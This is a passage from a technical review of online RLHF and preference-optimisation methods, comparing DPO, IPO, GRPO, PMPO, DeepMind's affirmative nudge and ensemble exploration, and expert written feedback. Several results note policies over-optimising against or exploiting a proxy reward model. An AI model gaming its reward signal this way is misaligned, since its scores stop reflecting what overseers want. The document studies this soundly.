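*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) derives a multiplier of the DPO form. When the policy equals the reference, the IPO, DPO and policy-gradient updates are the same. As the gap between the policy and the reference grows, the direct losses' updates weaken and then reverse, at a gap of 4 for IPO and 22 for DPO. The policy-gradient update stays at full strength, and only the separate KL penalty counteracts it.

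### How far the two approaches differ

For IPO, even that difference disappears on average. The term −βρ in its multiplier acts as a KL penalty towards the reference policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models Through Online Preference Optimisation* proves that if both responses come from the current policy, the expected IPO update points in the same direction as a policy gradient on the win probability with that penalty. Online DPO has a different objective. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, annotators prefer one of them 90% of the time, and β is 1. Online IPO and the policy gradient both settle on a probability of 0.60 for the better response, while online DPO settles on 0.90.

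A similar result holds for scores. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, analyse a version of REINFORCE that subtracts the KL penalty from each response's reward and then subtracts the average for the prompt. They show that this is the same as gradient descent on the variance of the penalised rewards. With two responses per prompt, the sample variance is

½ · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′) − βρ)²

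which is half the distillation loss of Fisch and colleagues. A supervised loss on reward-model scores and a policy gradient on the same scores can therefore be one update under two names. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) finds a related match for larger groups. With a squared distance, the gradient of its online loss is that of leave-one-out REINFORCE, which compares each response's reward with the average of the others.

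Like DPO, GRPO learns by contrasting answers. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that when answers are simply right or wrong, one GRPO step raises the average log-probability of the right answers relative to that of the wrong ones. The step is multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a group of 16, this is 0.5 if eight answers are right, 0.24 if one is, and zero if none are, just as DPO can't form a pair from answers that are all wrong.

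The approaches still require different data. A direct loss can train on pairs from any source, at the risk of poor coverage. A plain policy gradient assumes that the current policy produced the responses. Cao and colleagues prove that a broad class of updates trained on another policy's responses leaves the best policy unchanged only under certain conditions. One way to meet them is to weight each response by how much more likely the best policy is to produce it, but these weights become extremely noisy for long responses. The other is to combine a KL penalty with a suitable baseline, such as the average penalised reward for each prompt. This second option makes the update a regression, like IPO or distillation.

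### The affirmative nudge

Online RLHF had a serious problem: after some number of batches, the policy's win rate collapsed. Going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave a weaker policy. Asghari and colleagues instead added a small positive constant, ε, to every signal, which they call an affirmative nudge. The signal becomes p − ½ + ε, and the sum over both orders becomes

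(p − ½) · (∇log π_θ(y | x) − ∇log π_θ(y′ | x)) + ε · (∇log π_θ(y | x) + ∇log π_θ(y′ | x))

The new term adds ordinary supervised training on both responses. With ε at 0.05 and p at 0.9, it raises the multiplier on the better response from 0.40 to 0.45 and the multiplier on the worse response from −0.40 to −0.35. If the reward model rates the two responses equally, both become slightly more likely.

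The nudge probably helps because, like a supervised term added to a direct loss, it keeps both log-probabilities from falling together. The paper shows that the nudge prevents the collapse but doesn't test this explanation.

A constant can matter in the DeepMind system because the responses it trains on are not ordinary samples from the current policy. The system trains largely on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, and it samples each token from only the five most likely. With ordinary samples, a constant would have no effect on average, because probabilities add up to 1 and the average gradient of the log-probability is therefore zero.

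Cao and colleagues study the same kind of constant in a policy gradient trained on another policy's responses. There it adds supervised training towards whichever policy produced the data. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) likewise describes it as imitation of an older version of the model. Cao and colleagues prove that the constant makes the policy cautious, in the sense that it does as well as it can under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. The guarantee then depends on how well the data cover one good policy, rather than every policy as it would without the constant. The ideal constant shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts. The theorem assumes a fixed dataset and a fixed reference policy, and the DeepMind system has neither, so the theorem is only a plausible explanation of why the constant works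 there.

Asghari and colleagues also describe their update as a variant of PMPO, which Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, introduced for responses marked simply as accepted or rejected. PMPO maximises

α · E[log π_θ(accepted)] − (1 − α) · E[log π_θ(rejected)] − β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

When the reward model assigns probability 1 to y being better, a nudge of ε gives the two responses the same weights as PMPO with α = ½ + ε. The nudge therefore makes the policy learn slightly more from good responses than from bad ones.

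Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained Gemma 2B against a reward model with α at ½, treating the best two of four responses as accepted. PMPO learned about as well as DPO. Training on rejected responses alone was stable only with a strong KL penalty. The version that used both kinds of response learned fastest but was the quickest to exploit the reward model. Its win rate as judged by GPT-4 began to fall midway through training, so an update of this kind can still over-optimise.

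### The 100-member ensemble

The DeepMind reward model is a copy of the language model with a scoring head. For exploration, the researchers added an ensemble of 100 members. Each member sums the outputs of two small networks, one that keeps its random starting weights and one that learns from the labels. The fixed networks keep the members' predictions different where the labels provide little evidence. These additions increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

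The main head and the language model beneath it learn from every batch of labels. The ensemble members then train on the same labels with the language model held fixed. In SEA, by contrast, the language model beneath the ensemble never changes.

For each prompt, the policy samples 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. The infomax rule picks the pair on which the ensemble members' predictions vary most. One of the paper's examples asks whether a comment about water intake is positive or negative. The pair with the least variation was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." A label on the first pair would show only which wording annotators like. The researchers picked these examples with the ensemble's starting weights, before it had learned from any labels, so its disagreement reflected only how differently the language model represented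 the responses.

As in SEA, all the candidates come from one improving policy, so infomax probably wastes fewer labels on bad responses than it did in some other experiments. The paper compares infomax only with random pairs, so Thompson sampling might have worked as well or better.

Online RLHF trains the policy on four pairs for every label. For each of the 64 prompts in a batch, it uses the labelled pair and the pair with the highest and lowest scores. It then draws 64 new prompts, asks for no labels, and trains on two pairs for each. The reward model supplies the signal for all four pairs, so the annotator's choices affect the policy only through that model. SEA, by contrast, also trains its policy on annotators' labels directly.

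### The measured gain and the projected one

Information-directed exploration had the best win rates of the four schemes. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched offline RLHF with 200,000, at least a tenfold reduction. That reduction reflects the combined benefits of continual updates, the nudge and active exploration. SEA's two- to fivefold reduction is relative to passive online training, so the two figures can't be used to compare how well the systems explore.

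The paper also projects that exploration with a million labels would match offline RLHF with a billion, a gain of 1,000 times. Nobody ran either experiment. The researchers fitted a curve to each scheme's win rates, where n is the number of labels:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n / a)^(−b)

The constant a is the number of labels at which the win rate is 50%, and b sets how quickly the rest of the curve rises. For offline RLHF, the projection extends 5,000 times beyond the last measurement.

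The result is very sensitive to the fitted exponents. A gain of 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline RLHF. A ratio of 1.8 would give a projected gain of about 230, and a ratio of 2.6 would give about 5,200. The formula also assumes that both schemes would eventually win every comparison. If offline RLHF levelled off sooner, it might never catch up, however many labels it used, and a ratio of label counts would be meaningless.

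The measured tenfold saving is better supported, but the same model supplied the labels and judged the policy, which is also a weakness of the BPO and SEA results on Reddit summaries.

### Whether the policy gradient was necessary

Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy online without a reward model. Their best attempt improved somewhat on offline RLHF but fell well short of online RLHF. This supports separate reward learning, but it isn't evidence against direct losses, because removing the reward model also removed the extra pairs it scored. The paper doesn't test the loss alone, which would mean keeping the reward model and the choice of pairs and replacing only the policy update with DPO or IPO.

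The closest comparison comes from Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and GRPO, using the same existing reward model for general requests and a program to check answers to mathematics problems. For general requests, DPO learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, and GRPO from all the scores. A version of GPT-4 Turbo judged the two chat benchmarks:

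| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 59.1% |

Sampling fresh responses mattered much more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. The small differences between the two depended on the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, GRPO scored 54.3% on Arena-Hard and DPO scored 50.4%. DPO didn't need fresh responses at every step, as it still scored 81.6% on AlpacaEval 2 when the model that generated the responses was updated only every ten steps.

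*Human Alignment of Large Language Models Through Online Preference Optimisation* reports an earlier experiment with a signal closer to DeepMind's. The experiment trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise news articles, using win probabilities from a learned preference model. Online DPO's summaries beat those from a policy gradient on p − ½ in 52% of comparisons (with a standard deviation of 4 points), SLiC's in 52%, and IPO's in 62%. IPO may have done better because each of its updates uses both responses, while this policy gradient changed the log-probability of only one. DeepMind's version uses both orders, so it changes both log-probabilities.

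Neither study collected new human labels or explored actively. Their results suggest that a direct loss could replace DeepMind's policy gradient without a large drop in performance, although the direct loss might need its own protection against collapse.

### Written feedback from scarce experts

A comparison gives the reward model at most one bit of information. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies tasks on which only a few experts can judge the answers. The expert gives each judged response a written critique and a score. A proxy reward model, based on the same language model as the policy, learns from this feedback. The policy then trains against the proxy with a method similar to GRPO, and the expert judges new responses as the policy changes.

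The experiments covered two tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments. Larger Claude models played the expert. Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements and raised the average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. The table gives the share of that improvement that each method achieved, and how many times fewer judgements it used:

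| How the proxy learned from the expert | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Plans, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Scoring guidelines in its prompt | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer | About 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on fewer critiques | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more critiques | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Fine-tuning worked much better than changing the prompt. For Haiku 4.5, adding guidelines to the prompt was no better than giving the proxy no feedback.

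The written critiques were important. When Ye and Benton trained another proxy on the same number of story judgements but gave it only the scores, the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps after every update. A proxy trained on critiques without scores did as well as one trained on both. These judgement counts aren't comparable with DeepMind's, because writing a detailed critique would take a person far longer than choosing between two answers.

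Feedback on fresh responses also made the proxy more robust. The researchers took the proxies from successive rounds of story training and used each to train a new policy from scratch. Policies trained with the second- and third-round proxies achieved the full improvement, but the policy trained with the first-round proxy, which was trained only on the starting model's stories, did not. All three proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on stories from near the starting model, but agreement fell less for the later proxies as the policy changed.

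Choosing informative examples did not make the proxy agree with the expert more closely than choosing at random did. From a pool of about 100 responses, the researchers selected either those on which the proxy's repeated scores varied most or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. They tested this only when putting five or ten examples into a prompt, where results varied more between prompts written from the same examples than between selection rules. Selection might matter more for fine-tuning on thousands of critiques.
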